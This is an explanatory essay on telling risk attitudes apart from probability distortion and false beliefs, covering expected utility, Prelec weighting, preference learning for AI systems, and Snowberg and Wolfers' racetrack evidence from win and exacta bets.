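# Separating Human Risk Attitudes from Probability Distortion When Learning Preferences from Choices

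## What are risk attitudes and probability distortions, and why separate them?

A risk attitude is a person's disposition to accept or avoid gambles, such as preferring a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. A probability distortion is a gap between an event's actual probability and the probability a person acts on. Both affect which gambles people take, and economists and psychologists have spent decades trying to tell them apart in betting markets, insurance records and laboratories. Designers of AI systems now face the same problem, because many of these systems learn what people want from their choices.

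Consider a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, so it returns $1 on average. Maria would pay up to $2 for it. Any of three explanations would produce exactly this price. She may value the big prize so highly that $100 is worth a hundred times as much to her as $2, though it is only fifty times the money. She may value money dollar for dollar and know that the chance is 1%, but weigh it as 2% when she decides. Or she may believe that the chance is 2%.

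Now suppose that an AI assistant buys tickets for Maria and knows the true odds. If she loves large prizes, it should pay the $2, since better information would not change what she wants. If she has the odds wrong, it should tell her so and not buy the ticket, because by her own preferences the ticket is worth only $1. The choice is harder if she knows the odds and overweights them anyway. She has no false belief to correct, so the assistant has to treat the extra weight either as part of what she wants or as a mistake that it should not repeat.

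The differences grow when the assistant moves on to other bets, such as a coin toss for $100. If Maria's taste for large prizes follows a simple power curve, she would pay about $55 for the toss. If she overweights small chances as experimental subjects typically do, she also slightly underweights 50% chances, and would pay a little under $49. If her only error was a false belief about the lottery, she would pay $50.

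### Utility and its curvature

Expected utility is the usual starting point. Give each outcome x of a gamble a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, multiply by the outcome's probability p, and add up:

EU = Σ p · u(x)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to choose means to one's ends. Under this theory, if a person's beliefs are correct, her risk attitude can come only from utility curvature, which is how the value of an extra dollar changes as the amount grows. Someone for whom each further dollar adds less value will turn down an even-money bet on a fair coin. Someone for whom each further dollar adds more will seek out gambles, as Maria does if she loves large prizes. Someone with straight-line utility, for whom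 every dollar adds the same value, cares only about the average payoff.

The curvature of a utility function has trouble explaining caution over small bets on its own. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, a survey of the economic evidence, recount an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin. If a person would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or win $10.10 at any level of wealth, expected utility implies that she would also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Enough curvature to explain her caution over $10 therefore implies absurd caution over $1,000. Since people are cautious over small stakes and reasonably cautious over moderate ones, Rabin concluded that something besides curvature must affect their choices. The survey also gives a possible reply, that people are solving lifetime problems, so one utility function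 need not apply to every decision.

### Probability weighting

Another difficulty is how people treat probabilities. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, describes a person who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000. The same person might also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Under expected utility, no utility function allows both choices, because the second pair is the first with every probability cut by the same factor. The choices are still easy to understand, since certainty feels very different from a coin toss, while one chance in a million feels much like two.

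Probability weighting accommodates this by letting known probabilities enter the decision nonlinearly. A function w turns each probability into the weight the person acts on. Prelec derived one widely used version from a set of axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1

When γ = 1, w(p) = p and the model reduces to expected utility. When γ is below 1, the function raises probabilities below 1/e (about 0.37) and lowers those above it. As γ decreases, the curve flattens in the middle, and when γ is near zero, the person treats almost all uncertain chances alike. Prelec plotted the curve with γ at 0.65, close to several estimates from experiments. The table gives the weights for that value and for one that produces milder distortion.

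| True probability | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 79.3% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 95.1% |

When γ is 0.65, a one-in-a-million chance is weighted as 0.40% and a two-in-a-million chance as 0.48%, so doubling the chance raises its weight by only a fifth. Anyone who values $300,000 about 1.2 to 2.2 times as much as $100,000 will then make both choices in Prelec's example.

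The same curve applies to losses. Extra weight on small chances makes lottery tickets more attractive and rare accidents more frightening, so the same person may well buy both lottery tickets and insurance. At higher probabilities the effect reverses, making likely gains less attractive and likely losses less frightening.

### Belief, and the general form

Misperceived odds are false beliefs about how likely an event is, which correct information would remove. Laboratory experiments can exclude them fairly easily. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) point out in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* that if experimenters tell a subject an event has a 3% chance and she behaves as though it had 7%, a false belief is not the reason. Outside the laboratory, the 3% is the researcher's own estimate, so a false belief could well be the reason.

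A "decision weight" is the number that multiplies an outcome's utility in a person's choice, whichever of these causes produced it. Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004), warns against reading these weights as beliefs. Someone who gives a chance of 0.001 a weight of 0.01 does not necessarily think the chance is 0.01, and may only overweight it when deciding.

Both causes can operate in the same person, one after the other. She forms a belief b(p) about an event whose true probability is p, then weights that belief, then applies the result to the utility of the outcome:

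V = Σ w(b(p)) · u(x)

Psychologists arrived at this two-stage picture from experiments. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, predicted people's choices about uncertain events from their probability judgments and their choices between gambles with known odds. An example shows why the order of the stages matters. Someone who believes that a 1% chance is 2%, and who weights probabilities with γ at 0.65, acts as if the chance were 8.8%. If she learns the true chance, that figure falls only to 6.7%, not to 1%, because the information corrects b but doesn't change w.

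Beliefs and attitudes are harder to separate when nobody knows the probabilities. Wakker measures the belief component, b, by finding the known probability that a person would be equally willing to bet on. For an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion, many people give a matching probability below one half for red and also for black. These numbers make little sense as beliefs, since one of the colors must come up and the two probabilities should add up to one. They may partly reflect a dislike of betting on unknown odds, in which case b includes some attitude as well as belief.

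The formula also doesn't cover everything people do. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied choices like those in Prelec's example over a wide range of probabilities and payoffs, and found regularities that no prominent model explains. The formula is best treated as a working model that separates three possible causes.

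### Several prizes at once

The formula works as written for a gamble with a single prize. With several prizes, weighting each probability separately leads to absurd choices. Suppose a gamble pays $100, $99 or $98, each with a chance of one third. At γ = 0.65, each chance is weighted as 34.5%, so the weights add up to more than 100%. A person who values money dollar for dollar would then judge the gamble to be worth about $102.60 and prefer it to a sure $100, although it can never pay more than $100.

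The economist John Quiggin proposed the usual fix, rank-dependent weighting, in 1982. An outcome's weight depends partly on its rank from best to worst. The person weights the chance of getting a given outcome or a better one, and the outcome's own weight is how much it adds to the weighted chance of getting something better.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if horse A wins and $50 if horse B wins, and each horse has a 10% chance. With γ at 0.65, a 10% chance gets a weight of 17.9%, which goes to the $100 prize. The chance of winning at least $50 is 20%, which gets a weight of 25.6%, so the $50 prize gets the difference, 7.7%. Winning nothing gets the remaining 74.4%. The two prizes are equally likely, but the $100 prize gets more than twice the weight of the $50 prize because it is the best outcome. Diecidue and Wakker, in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, argue that weighting outcomes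 by rank is not only a technical fix but also reflects how people think, since an optimist focuses on the best outcome and a pessimist on the worst.

Swapping the two prizes also swaps the weights, so horse B now gets the 17.9%. A false belief does not depend on the prizes, so someone who overestimates horse A's chance of winning does so whichever prize is attached to it.

### What changes when the explanation changes

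In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues work through a case in which two explanations fit the same purchases but predict different choices for the next one. Households face a 5% chance of losing $10,000, and a researcher knows how many of them buy full insurance at each price. That demand can be fitted by expected utility or by a model in which every household gives the loss a weight of 10%.

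A regulator now requires every policy to carry a $2,500 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. For a household that would pay exactly $1,500 for full coverage, the survey's equations value the new policy at about $1,340 under expected utility and about $1,220 under the 10% weight. The values differ because the average loss is only $500, and under expected utility the other $1,000 of the price must come from curvature alone. A strongly curved utility makes people especially keen to insure against the largest part of a risk, which the new policy still covers.

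If the 10% turns out to be a false belief, valuing the insurance also requires deciding whether to measure the household's welfare by its own beliefs or by the actual odds.

### How machines learn preferences

Preference learning means inferring a reward or utility function from a person's choices, comparisons or behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. A program fitted a reward function to the answers while an agent trained to maximize it. Developers align language models in much the same way. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes it as standard to learn a reward model from pairwise comparisons and then train the language model against it.

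The link between values and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 1, the person chooses evenly between two options of equal value, picks an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time, and picks one that is better by three units 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle. Economists call the formula the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the correspondence. The learner searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

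The rule allows for noise in people's choices but doesn't specify how V should treat chance. The learner needs a fuller choice model for that, meaning an assumption about how preferences and beliefs produce choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, observe that most existing methods take V to be an expected utility. This does little harm when people compare finished clips. But when they compare actions with uncertain results, such as a robot's route through a crowd with a small chance of a collision, the learned reward may mix up what people value with how they weight uncertainty. A learner that assumes expected utility and is given the true lottery odds can explain Maria's $2 only through u. It will infer that she loves large prizes, and it would pay $55 for her coin toss.

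### Two meanings of "risk attitude"

Much of the evidence on such choices comes from racetracks. Bets on unlikely winners return less on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) sort the explanations into two classes, one in which bettors love risk and one in which they misperceive probabilities.

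Part of the dispute between these classes is about terminology. "Risk attitude" can mean utility curvature alone (the narrow sense) or utility curvature together with probability weighting (the wide sense). If Maria values every extra dollar equally but overweights small chances, she is risk neutral in the narrow sense, while in the wide sense she seeks risk in lotteries and slightly avoids it in coin tosses. Wakker uses the wide sense and treats w as part of risk attitude. Snowberg and Wolfers classify the same kind of function as a misperception, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it can also be read as a preference over types of gambles.

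Two researchers could therefore agree on the betting data, yet one could report that bettors misjudge the odds and the other that they have an unusual taste for risk. For Maria's assistant, these labels matter less than whether she would still pay $2 after seeing the true odds, and evidence against curvature does not settle that.

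## Why can the same bets be explained by tastes or by misperceived odds?

Snowberg and Wolfers calculated betting returns from more than five million horse starts at American racetracks between 1992 and 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61 cents on the dollar. At 100/1, a winning $1 ticket earns $100 and returns the dollar staked. Random bets lost 23 cents, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 cents. Bettors on the longshots were therefore paying heavily for a small chance of a large prize.

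In American racing, bettors set the odds themselves through the pari-mutuel system. The track pools the money bet on a race, takes a cut and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Suppose bettors stake $10,000 in total, $1,000 of it on one horse, and the track takes 18%. If that horse wins, its backers share $8,200, so each dollar returns $8.20 and the odds are 7.2/1. The odds therefore show what share of the money was bet on each horse. Random bets lose more than the track's cut because someone who picks at random backs longshots as often as favorites, while the crowd puts most of its money on favorites.

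In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), Griffith compared these shares with how often horses won, using 1,386 races from 1947. Bettors were right on average, but horses with more than about a 16% chance won more often than the betting implied, and horses with a smaller chance won less often. Griffith repeated this with races from August 1934, a time when he assumed bettors had far less money, and the crossover point was similar, at 18%. He noted that the effect could come from misjudging the odds or from preferring certain odds, and that it matched a laboratory result in either case.

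Later studies found the same pattern in most places. Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, report it for 34,443 British races, where bookmakers set the odds. Bettors lost less than 10 pence on the pound at even odds and about 25 pence at 10/1. Studies of Hong Kong and Japan found no such pattern, and *Parallax and Tax* (2019) reports the same for some tracks in its data.

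### Bettors who know the odds and love risk

Suppose first that bettors know every horse's true chance of winning. The economist Martin Weitzman asked what preferences would then explain their bets. His *Utility Analysis and Group Behavior* (1965) represents the whole crowd with one imaginary bettor, Mr. Avmart, the "average man at the race track". Since every horse attracts some money, Mr. Avmart must find all the bets equally good. If he thought one was better, he would put more money on it, and its odds would shorten until it was no better than the others.

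This indifference is enough to recover his utility function. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let losing a $1 bet have a utility of 0 and not betting a utility of 1. If a bet at odds O/1 wins with probability p, and Mr. Avmart is just willing to make it, then

p · U(O) = 1, so U(O) = 1/p

Researchers can estimate p from how often horses at those odds win, so each level of odds gives one point on the utility curve.

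Snowberg and Wolfers found a roughly constant loss of 18% between 4/1 and 9/1. A winning $1 ticket at 4/1 pays $5, stake included, so an average return of 82 cents means the horse wins 16.4% of the time. At 9/1 the ticket pays $10 and the horse wins 8.2% of the time. The utilities are 6.1 and 12.2. Doubling the payout doubles the utility, so Mr. Avmart shows no special liking for the riskier bet.

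If the 61% loss applies at exactly 100/1, the horse wins 0.39% of the time and the utility of the $101 payout is about 259. If utility had kept growing in proportion to the payout, it would be only 123. Each extra dollar of payout adds about 1.2 units of utility between $5 and $10, and an average of 2.7 units between $10 and $101. The utility curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper as the amount grows, and under expected utility this implies a love of risk.

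Weitzman found such a curve, covering amounts from $5 to $500, in about 12,000 races at four New York tracks. He sorted the horses into 257 groups by their odds. Ali, in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977), reached the same conclusion from 20,247 harness races, but grouped horses by their rank in the betting. He estimated that utility grows with the 1.18 power of money, so ten times the money is worth about fifteen times as much. By coincidence, almost exactly this curve would lead Maria to pay $2 for her lottery ticket.

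### Bettors who value money evenly and distort the odds

Now suppose that bettors value every dollar equally but act on a distorted probability π(p) in place of the true one. A winning $1 ticket returns O + 1 dollars, so a bettor who is just willing to buy it must satisfy

π(p) · (O + 1) = 1, so π(p) = 1/(O + 1)

Taken literally, this formula implies that bettors overestimate almost every horse's chances. At 4/1, they would bet as if a horse had a 20% chance of winning when its true chance is 16.4%, and with an 18% track cut the chances in each race would add up to 122%. Because the excess comes from the track's cut, Snowberg and Wolfers scale the probabilities down by the cut in each race, which ranges from 15% to 22% in their data. At 18%, the formula becomes 0.82/(O + 1), which is the horse's share of the money bet.

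After this adjustment, bettors have the chances right at 4/1 and 9/1. At 100/1, they act on a chance of 0.81% when the true chance is 0.39%. The table adds a favorite at even money, assuming that bets on it lose 5.5%, the average for favorites.

| Odds | Average loss | True chance | Utility of winning, if beliefs are correct | Utility if proportional to payout | Chance acted on, if every dollar counts equally |
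|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 5.5% | 47.3% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 41.0% |
| 4/1 | 18% | 16.4% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16.4% |
| 9/1 | 18% | 8.2% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 8.2% |
| 100/1 | 61% | 0.39% | 259 | 123 | 0.81% |

The adjustment doesn't explain why anyone bets at all. A person who values every dollar equally and knows that a typical bet loses 18% should keep her money. Presumably she bets because she enjoys a day at the races. If she enjoys it equally whichever horse she backs, her enjoyment doesn't affect which horse she chooses, so the comparison is still valid.

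The distortion is also much milder than in the laboratory. Snowberg and Wolfers found that Prelec's weighting function fits their data closely when γ is 0.928. At that value, a 0.39% chance is treated as about 0.74%, while at the 0.65 typical of experiments it would be treated as 4.7%. Either racetrack bettors distort probabilities less than experimental subjects do, or they distort them just as much and a utility curve that flattens for large prizes hides most of the effect.

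### Why more win bets do not help

Both explanations fit the average returns perfectly. A ticket at 100/1 returns an average of 39 cents, while a ticket at 4/1 returns 82 cents, or 2.1 times as much. A researcher can attribute the difference to the prize, with the utility of winning at 100/1 being 2.1 times what proportionality would give, or to the probability, with bettors acting on 2.1 times the true chance.

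Tastes and misperceived odds can also each explain part of the difference. A bettor who values the $101 payout at 1.45 times the proportional figure, and acts as if the chance of winning were 1.45 times the true chance, would make the same bets, because 1.45 × 1.45 is about 2.1. We can infer only the product of a decision weight and a utility from win bets, so infinitely many mixtures fit as well as either explanation alone.

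Statisticians call each pure model "just-identified" because it has one free value for each level of odds, and the data supply one average return to set that value. With data from another million races, researchers could estimate the return at 100/1 more precisely, but they would then revise both curves to match, and both would still fit exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for either model.

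Researchers can choose between the two explanations by restricting each to a simple curve. Snowberg and Wolfers report that a one-parameter utility function, with constant absolute risk aversion, also fits reasonably well. With their estimate of its parameter, the utility of winning at 100/1 is about 266, close to the 259 in the table. If one simple curve fitted much better than the other, a researcher might prefer it. But that would compare only two particular formulas, and a different risk-loving curve could reverse the result.

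The averages leave out which horses ran against each other. If bettors know the true chances and love risk, the ratio between two horses' chances of winning depends only on their odds, but if bettors distort probabilities, it can also depend on the rest of the field. Comparing the same pair of odds across many races could therefore, in principle, distinguish the two explanations. For this reason, Snowberg and Wolfers limit their claim of equivalence in the journal version of their paper to average returns at each level of odds.

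In practice, the studies that compared fields in this way had to assume particular formulas to keep the calculations manageable, and they reached different conclusions. Jullien and Salanié (2000), who studied British races, favored distorted probabilities as the explanation, while Gandhi (2007) favored preferences. Chiappori, Salanié, Salanié and Gandhi (2012) let bettors differ and showed that, under certain conditions on their preferences, the distribution of those preferences can be inferred from betting data. In US races they found both varied tastes and nonlinear probability weighting. But their model treats this weighting as a preference, so the result doesn't show whether bettors know the true odds.

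Snowberg and Wolfers instead asked which explanation also predicts the prices of compound bets, such as a bet on which horses will finish first and second.

### Other tastes that fit the same bets

A love of risk is only one taste that could produce these bets. Golec and Tamarkin (1995), in *Do Betters Prefer Long Shots Because They Are Risk-Lovers*, weighed it against overconfidence in picking winners. In 1998 they proposed another taste, a liking for skewness. A gamble is positively skewed when it offers a small chance of a very large gain, as a lottery ticket does. They fitted this utility function, in which R is the odds:

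u(R) = −0.071 + 0.076R − 0.004R² + 0.0002R³

The utility curve bends downward up to odds of roughly 7/1 and upward after that, so a bettor with this utility function would be cautious among favorites and seek risk among longshots. Golec and Tamarkin interpret the negative squared term as a dislike of variance and the positive cubed term as a liking for skewness.

We can't tell from win bets whether bettors like variance or skewness. Cain and Peel (2004), in *Utility and the Skewness of Return in Gambling*, show that for a bet with a single prize, expected utility can be written in terms of the average return and either the variance or the skewness. Such a bet has only two features, its chance of winning and its prize, so once the average return is fixed, a longer shot has both more variance and more skewness. A bettor who moves from 4/1 to 9/1 at the same 18% average loss raises the standard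 deviation of a $1 bet from $1.85 to $2.74 and its skewness from 1.8 to 3.0.

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider studied about 4.5 million choices in online poker, pairing each gamble that had a small chance of winning with one that had an equally small chance of losing. The paired gambles have the same variance but opposite skewness. Skewness had a strong effect on the risks players took, and variance did not. This supports Golec and Tamarkin's view that skewness matters more than risk itself. But players who overweight small chances would also favor skewed gambles, so the cause may not be a taste for large prizes.

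Bettors may also enjoy the bragging rights that come with winning at long odds, as the economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba suggested. Snowberg and Wolfers add this to the model by treating the utility of a win as the sum of the utility from the money and the utility from the bragging rights. Win bets reveal only the total, so at 100/1, the 136 units of utility beyond the proportional 123 could come from the money, the bragging rights, or both.

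The thrill of holding a longshot ticket, which a bettor enjoys even if the horse loses, works similarly. Someone who knows the odds and values every dollar equally expects to lose 43 cents more per dollar by betting at 100/1 instead of 4/1. She will still choose the longshot if the extra excitement is worth that much to her. Jullien and Salanié object that this explanation could fit any pattern of returns, because nobody has independent evidence of how thrilling each bet is, so a researcher could choose whatever amounts of excitement match the data.

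Their own estimates have the same ambiguity. In the British data, they allowed bettors to weight the chance of losing separately from the chance of winning, and found most of the distortion in the chance of losing. In a simplified version, a bettor values a bet at

V = p · O − H(1 − p)

where H(1 − p) is the weight on losing. This can be rearranged as

V = [p(O + 1) − 1] − [H(1 − p) − (1 − p)]

The first bracket is the average profit. The second is the extra weight on losing, which for most horses increases with their chance of winning. This makes favorites less attractive, even to bettors who dislike risk. But a bettor who weights every probability correctly and gets less fun from backing favorites would have the same V. Jullien and Salanié conclude that their data cannot distinguish this taste from a distortion of probability.

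### Two questions in one dispute

Snowberg and Wolfers concede in their conclusion that "risk-love" and "misperceptions" are not very accurate labels, because each covers a wider range of theories. They say their method works whether π reflects false beliefs or preferences, since it tests only whether bettors respond nonlinearly to money or to probability.

If the nonlinearity is in the probabilities, bettors may believe that a 100/1 horse has a 0.81% chance of winning, or they may know that it has a 0.39% chance and bet as if it were 0.81%. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that tracks mislead uninformed bettors into such false beliefs by suggesting inflated chances for longshots.

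The two possibilities predict different responses to information. Suppose a track printed each horse's true chance of winning in the program and everyone believed it. If bettors had only been mistaken, they would move money off the 100/1 horse until its odds reached about 211/1, where bets on it would lose the same 18% on average as bets on the others. Its odds would stay at 100/1 if bettors had been overweighting a chance they already knew, or if they had known the chance and loved large prizes.

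## What did the prices of compound bets show?

Racetracks take bets on more than the winner. An exacta is a bet on which horses will finish first and second, in order. A quinella is a bet on the first two in either order, and a trifecta is on the first three in order. Each type has its own betting pool, so its prices can differ from those predicted from the win odds.

Snowberg and Wolfers used these prices to test the two explanations of the favorite-longshot bias. Win bets are enough to recover a complete utility or distortion curve. If bettors carry the same tastes or distortions over to exactas, the curve that fits win bets should also predict exacta prices without further adjustment. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that, under expected utility, a person's reactions to complicated gambles can be predicted from her reactions to simple ones. Snowberg and Wolfers proposed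 the test in *Examining Explanations of a Market Anomaly* (2008) and gave the full results in 2010.

Snowberg and Wolfers used racing records covering 6.4 million starts. They dropped races with complications such as dead heats, which left 5.6 million starts for estimating the two curves. For 206,808 of the remaining races, they also had the payout on at least one winning compound bet. The records omit what losing combinations would have paid. They also contain too few horses at odds beyond 200/1 to extend the curves that far, so Snowberg and Wolfers could not price the compound bets with the longest odds, most of which are trifectas.

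### Two rules for pricing an exacta

An exacta on horse A and then horse B pays if A wins and B comes second. A wins with probability p_A, and B comes second with probability p_B|A given that A has won. Let E_AB be the exacta's odds. As with win bets, the odds should settle where bettors are just willing to bet.

Suppose first that bettors know the chances and love risk. They see one prize with one overall chance, so

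p_A · p_B|A · U(E_AB) = 1

Win bets have already revealed the utility curve, since U(O) = 1/p. Let O_B|A be the odds at which bettors would back a horse to win if its chance of winning were p_B|A. Then

E_AB = U⁻¹(U(O_A) · U(O_B|A))

Here U⁻¹ means reading the utility curve backward, from a utility to the odds that provide it.

Now suppose that bettors value every dollar equally and distort the chance at each step:

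π(p_A) · π(p_B|A) · (E_AB + 1) = 1

In win bets π(p) = 1/(O + 1), so

E_AB = (O_A + 1)(O_B|A + 1) − 1

This is also the profit from putting $1 on A and, if A wins, staking the whole payout on B at odds of O_B|A.

Both rules need a figure for B's chance of coming second, which the win odds do not give directly. Harville's *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions* (1973, reprinted in 2008) introduced the usual solution and applied it to 335 thoroughbred races:

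p_B|A = p_B / (1 − p_A)

The formula removes the winner and scales up the other horses' chances so they add up to 100%. If A has a 20% chance of winning and B has 10%, B's chance of coming second after A wins is 10/80, or 12.5%. In the distortion model, Snowberg and Wolfers apply the formula to the chances bettors act on rather than to the true chances.

### A worked example

Snowberg and Wolfers illustrate the rules with a horse at 4/1 and another at 9/1, adjusting the figures slightly so that they can ignore the track's cut. Under the distortion model, bettors act as if these horses had 20% and 10% chances of winning. If the 4/1 horse wins, the other has a 12.5% chance of coming second, which corresponds to odds of 7/1, so the exacta should pay 39/1 (5 × 8 − 1). If the 9/1 horse wins, the other has a 20/90 chance of coming second, which corresponds to 3.5/1, so the exacta should pay 44/1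 (10 × 4.5 − 1). The quinella covers both orders, so bettors act as if its chance were 1/40 + 1/45, or 4.7%, and its odds should be about 20/1.

For the taste model, the table uses the one-parameter utility curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to win bets, together with Harville's formula.

| Bet | Distortion rule | Taste rule | Average odds observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta: 4/1 horse, then 9/1 horse | 39/1 | 33/1 | 39/1 |
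| Exacta: 9/1 horse, then 4/1 horse | 44/1 | 36/1 | 44/1 |
| Quinella on both horses | 20/1 | 19/1 | 20/1 |

The taste rule predicts shorter odds because people who love risk will accept a worse average return on a riskier bet. In the win pool, bets on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 have ordinary returns, but bets on much longer shots have poor ones. An exacta on the 4/1 and 9/1 horses is also a long shot. If a love of risk explained those poor returns, bettors would accept a similarly poor return on the exacta, but its actual return is better.

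The published version of the paper reports that a horse at 39/1 wins about one race in 54, while an exacta at the same odds wins about one time in 40. Ignoring the track's cut, a dollar bet on the horse returns 74 cents on average, and a dollar bet on the exacta returns about a dollar. No utility function for money can make these two bets equally attractive to someone who knows the chances, because they pay the same prize and the exacta pays it more often.

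### How well each rule predicted prices

To compare predictions across all the races, Snowberg and Wolfers converted odds into the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the combination wins, so a ticket at 39/1 costs 2.5 cents. They measured how far each rule's prediction was from the actual price, as a percentage of that price. The table gives the average errors, first with Harville's formula and then with second-place and third-place chances estimated from race results.

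| Bet and method | Taste error | Distortion error | Share of bets that the distortion rule priced more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta, Harville | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Exacta, race results | 33.7% | 24.4% | 57.1% |
| Quinella, Harville | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Quinella, race results | 37.7% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| Trifecta, Harville | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |
| Trifecta, race results | 98.0% | 49.0% | 69.6% |

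The distortion rule did better in every comparison, by margins far larger than sampling error. The samples contained 197,551 exactas, 70,169 quinellas and 137,756 trifectas. The rule also did better when Snowberg and Wolfers weighted races by the size of the betting pool, dropped bets with very long predicted odds, or measured prices in other ways.

Trifectas separate the rules most clearly because their longer odds carry a larger risk penalty. If a 2/1 horse finishes third behind the 4/1 and 9/1 horses, the distortion rule gives odds of 83/1 (5 × 8 × 2.1 − 1 = 83), while the same utility curve as before gives about 57/1.

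The distortion rule's advantage is small for quinellas. When Snowberg and Wolfers used race results in place of Harville's formula, it was closer than the taste rule on barely more than half the bets. It also priced exactas inaccurately, missing by 28% on average with Harville's formula and by 24% with race results. For exactas in which both horses had odds shorter than 10/1, which make up 70% of the sample, its errors were 16.8% smaller than the taste rule's. At long odds, neither rule explains the patterns well, and the taste rule was closer for some combinations.

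The missing prices of losing combinations could also bias the comparison, probably in the taste rule's favor. If exacta bettors know something that the win odds don't reflect, they will bet more on the combinations that are more likely to win. The winning exactas would then have shorter odds than similar exactas that lost, and the taste rule is the one that predicts shorter odds.

### Doubts about second place

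Harville's formula is an approximation. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, explain that it follows from assuming that horses' running times are independent and exponentially distributed, an assumption they say may be unrealistic. Their earlier work found systematic errors in the formula's predictions for Hong Kong races. A model with normally distributed running times fit better in Hong Kong and at the Meadowlands track in New Jersey. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) describes the formula as biased toward favorites.

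Snowberg and Wolfers found the same weakness in their own data. When the formula gave one horse a chance of finishing second that was ten percentage points higher than another's, the actual difference averaged about eight points. One possible reason is that a heavy favorite that fails to win may have been injured during the race, which would also make it unlikely to come second.

They therefore repeated the test without the formula, counting how often horses at particular odds came second to winners at particular odds. These are the "race results" rows in the table. Errors fell for both rules but were still smaller for the distortion rule, so poor estimates of the chance of finishing second do not explain its advantage.

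### Using exactas and quinellas together

The last test needs no separate estimate of second-place chances. Suppose A and B take the first two places. The chance that A finished ahead of B is the chance of the A-then-B exacta divided by the chance of the quinella. Under the taste model, a bet's chance is one divided by the utility of winning it, so

P(A first, given that A and B are the top two) = U(Q) / U(E_AB)

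where Q is the quinella's odds. The distortion model gives its own estimate by converting the betting odds back into true chances. Snowberg and Wolfers compared both estimates with the results of 60,288 races, using a regression that predicted whether the shorter-odds horse of the two had finished first. A well-calibrated forecast would have a coefficient of 1, meaning that when it rises by ten points, the horse finishes first ten points more often. The distortion model's coefficient was 0.63, and the taste model's was −0.59. Where the taste model rated the favored horse's chances higher, that horse came first less often.

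The 4/1 and 9/1 horses show how this can happen. When the 4/1 horse wins, the recorded exacta price is 39/1. The taste model applies a large risk penalty to this long shot, which implies a 1.8% chance. The quinella's shorter odds carry almost no penalty and imply a 4.6% chance, so the model gives the 4/1 horse only a 40% chance of having finished first. When the 9/1 horse wins, the recorded exacta price is 44/1, and the same calculation gives the 9/1 horse a 35% chance and the 4/1 horse 65%. The model's estimate for the 4/1 horse is therefore lower when that horse wins than when it loses. According to Snowberg and Wolfers, the 4/1 horse finishes first about 60% of the time when the two take the top places. The exacta odds in the example imply 53%.

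The negative coefficient thus comes from the same missing risk penalty as the pricing errors, combined with tracks recording only the winning exacta's price. It is not evidence of a second failure. The test is still useful because it makes no assumption about the race for second place. The result also held when Snowberg and Wolfers compared only races with similar win odds for the top two horses and similar quinella odds.

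### One overall chance or two steps

The distortion rule assumes that bettors distort the chance of each step and then multiply the results. They could instead work out the overall chance of the exacta and distort it once. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery, which means replacing a gamble that has several steps with a one-step gamble that has the same prizes and overall chances.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 only if two independent draws, each with a 10% chance, both succeed. Its overall chance of paying is 1%, the same as Maria's lottery ticket. Consider a person who values money dollar for dollar and has Prelec's weighting function with γ at 0.65. If she reduced the ticket to a single 1% chance, she would give that chance a weight of 6.7% and pay $6.70. If she judged each draw separately, she would give each 10% chance a weight of 17.9%, multiply the two weights to get 3.2%,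 and pay only $3.20.

If racetrack bettors reduce an exacta in this way, the distortion model becomes

π(p_A · p_B|A) · (E_AB + 1) = 1

Since π comes from the win pool, this equation gives the exacta the same odds as a horse with the same overall chance of winning, as does the taste model. Under either explanation, an exacta with a 1-in-54 chance should pay 39/1, because a horse with that chance pays 39/1. The two explanations therefore predict the same odds for every compound bet, just as they did for win bets. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge this, noting that evidence for what they call risk-love would have been equally consistent with distorted probabilities combined with reduction.

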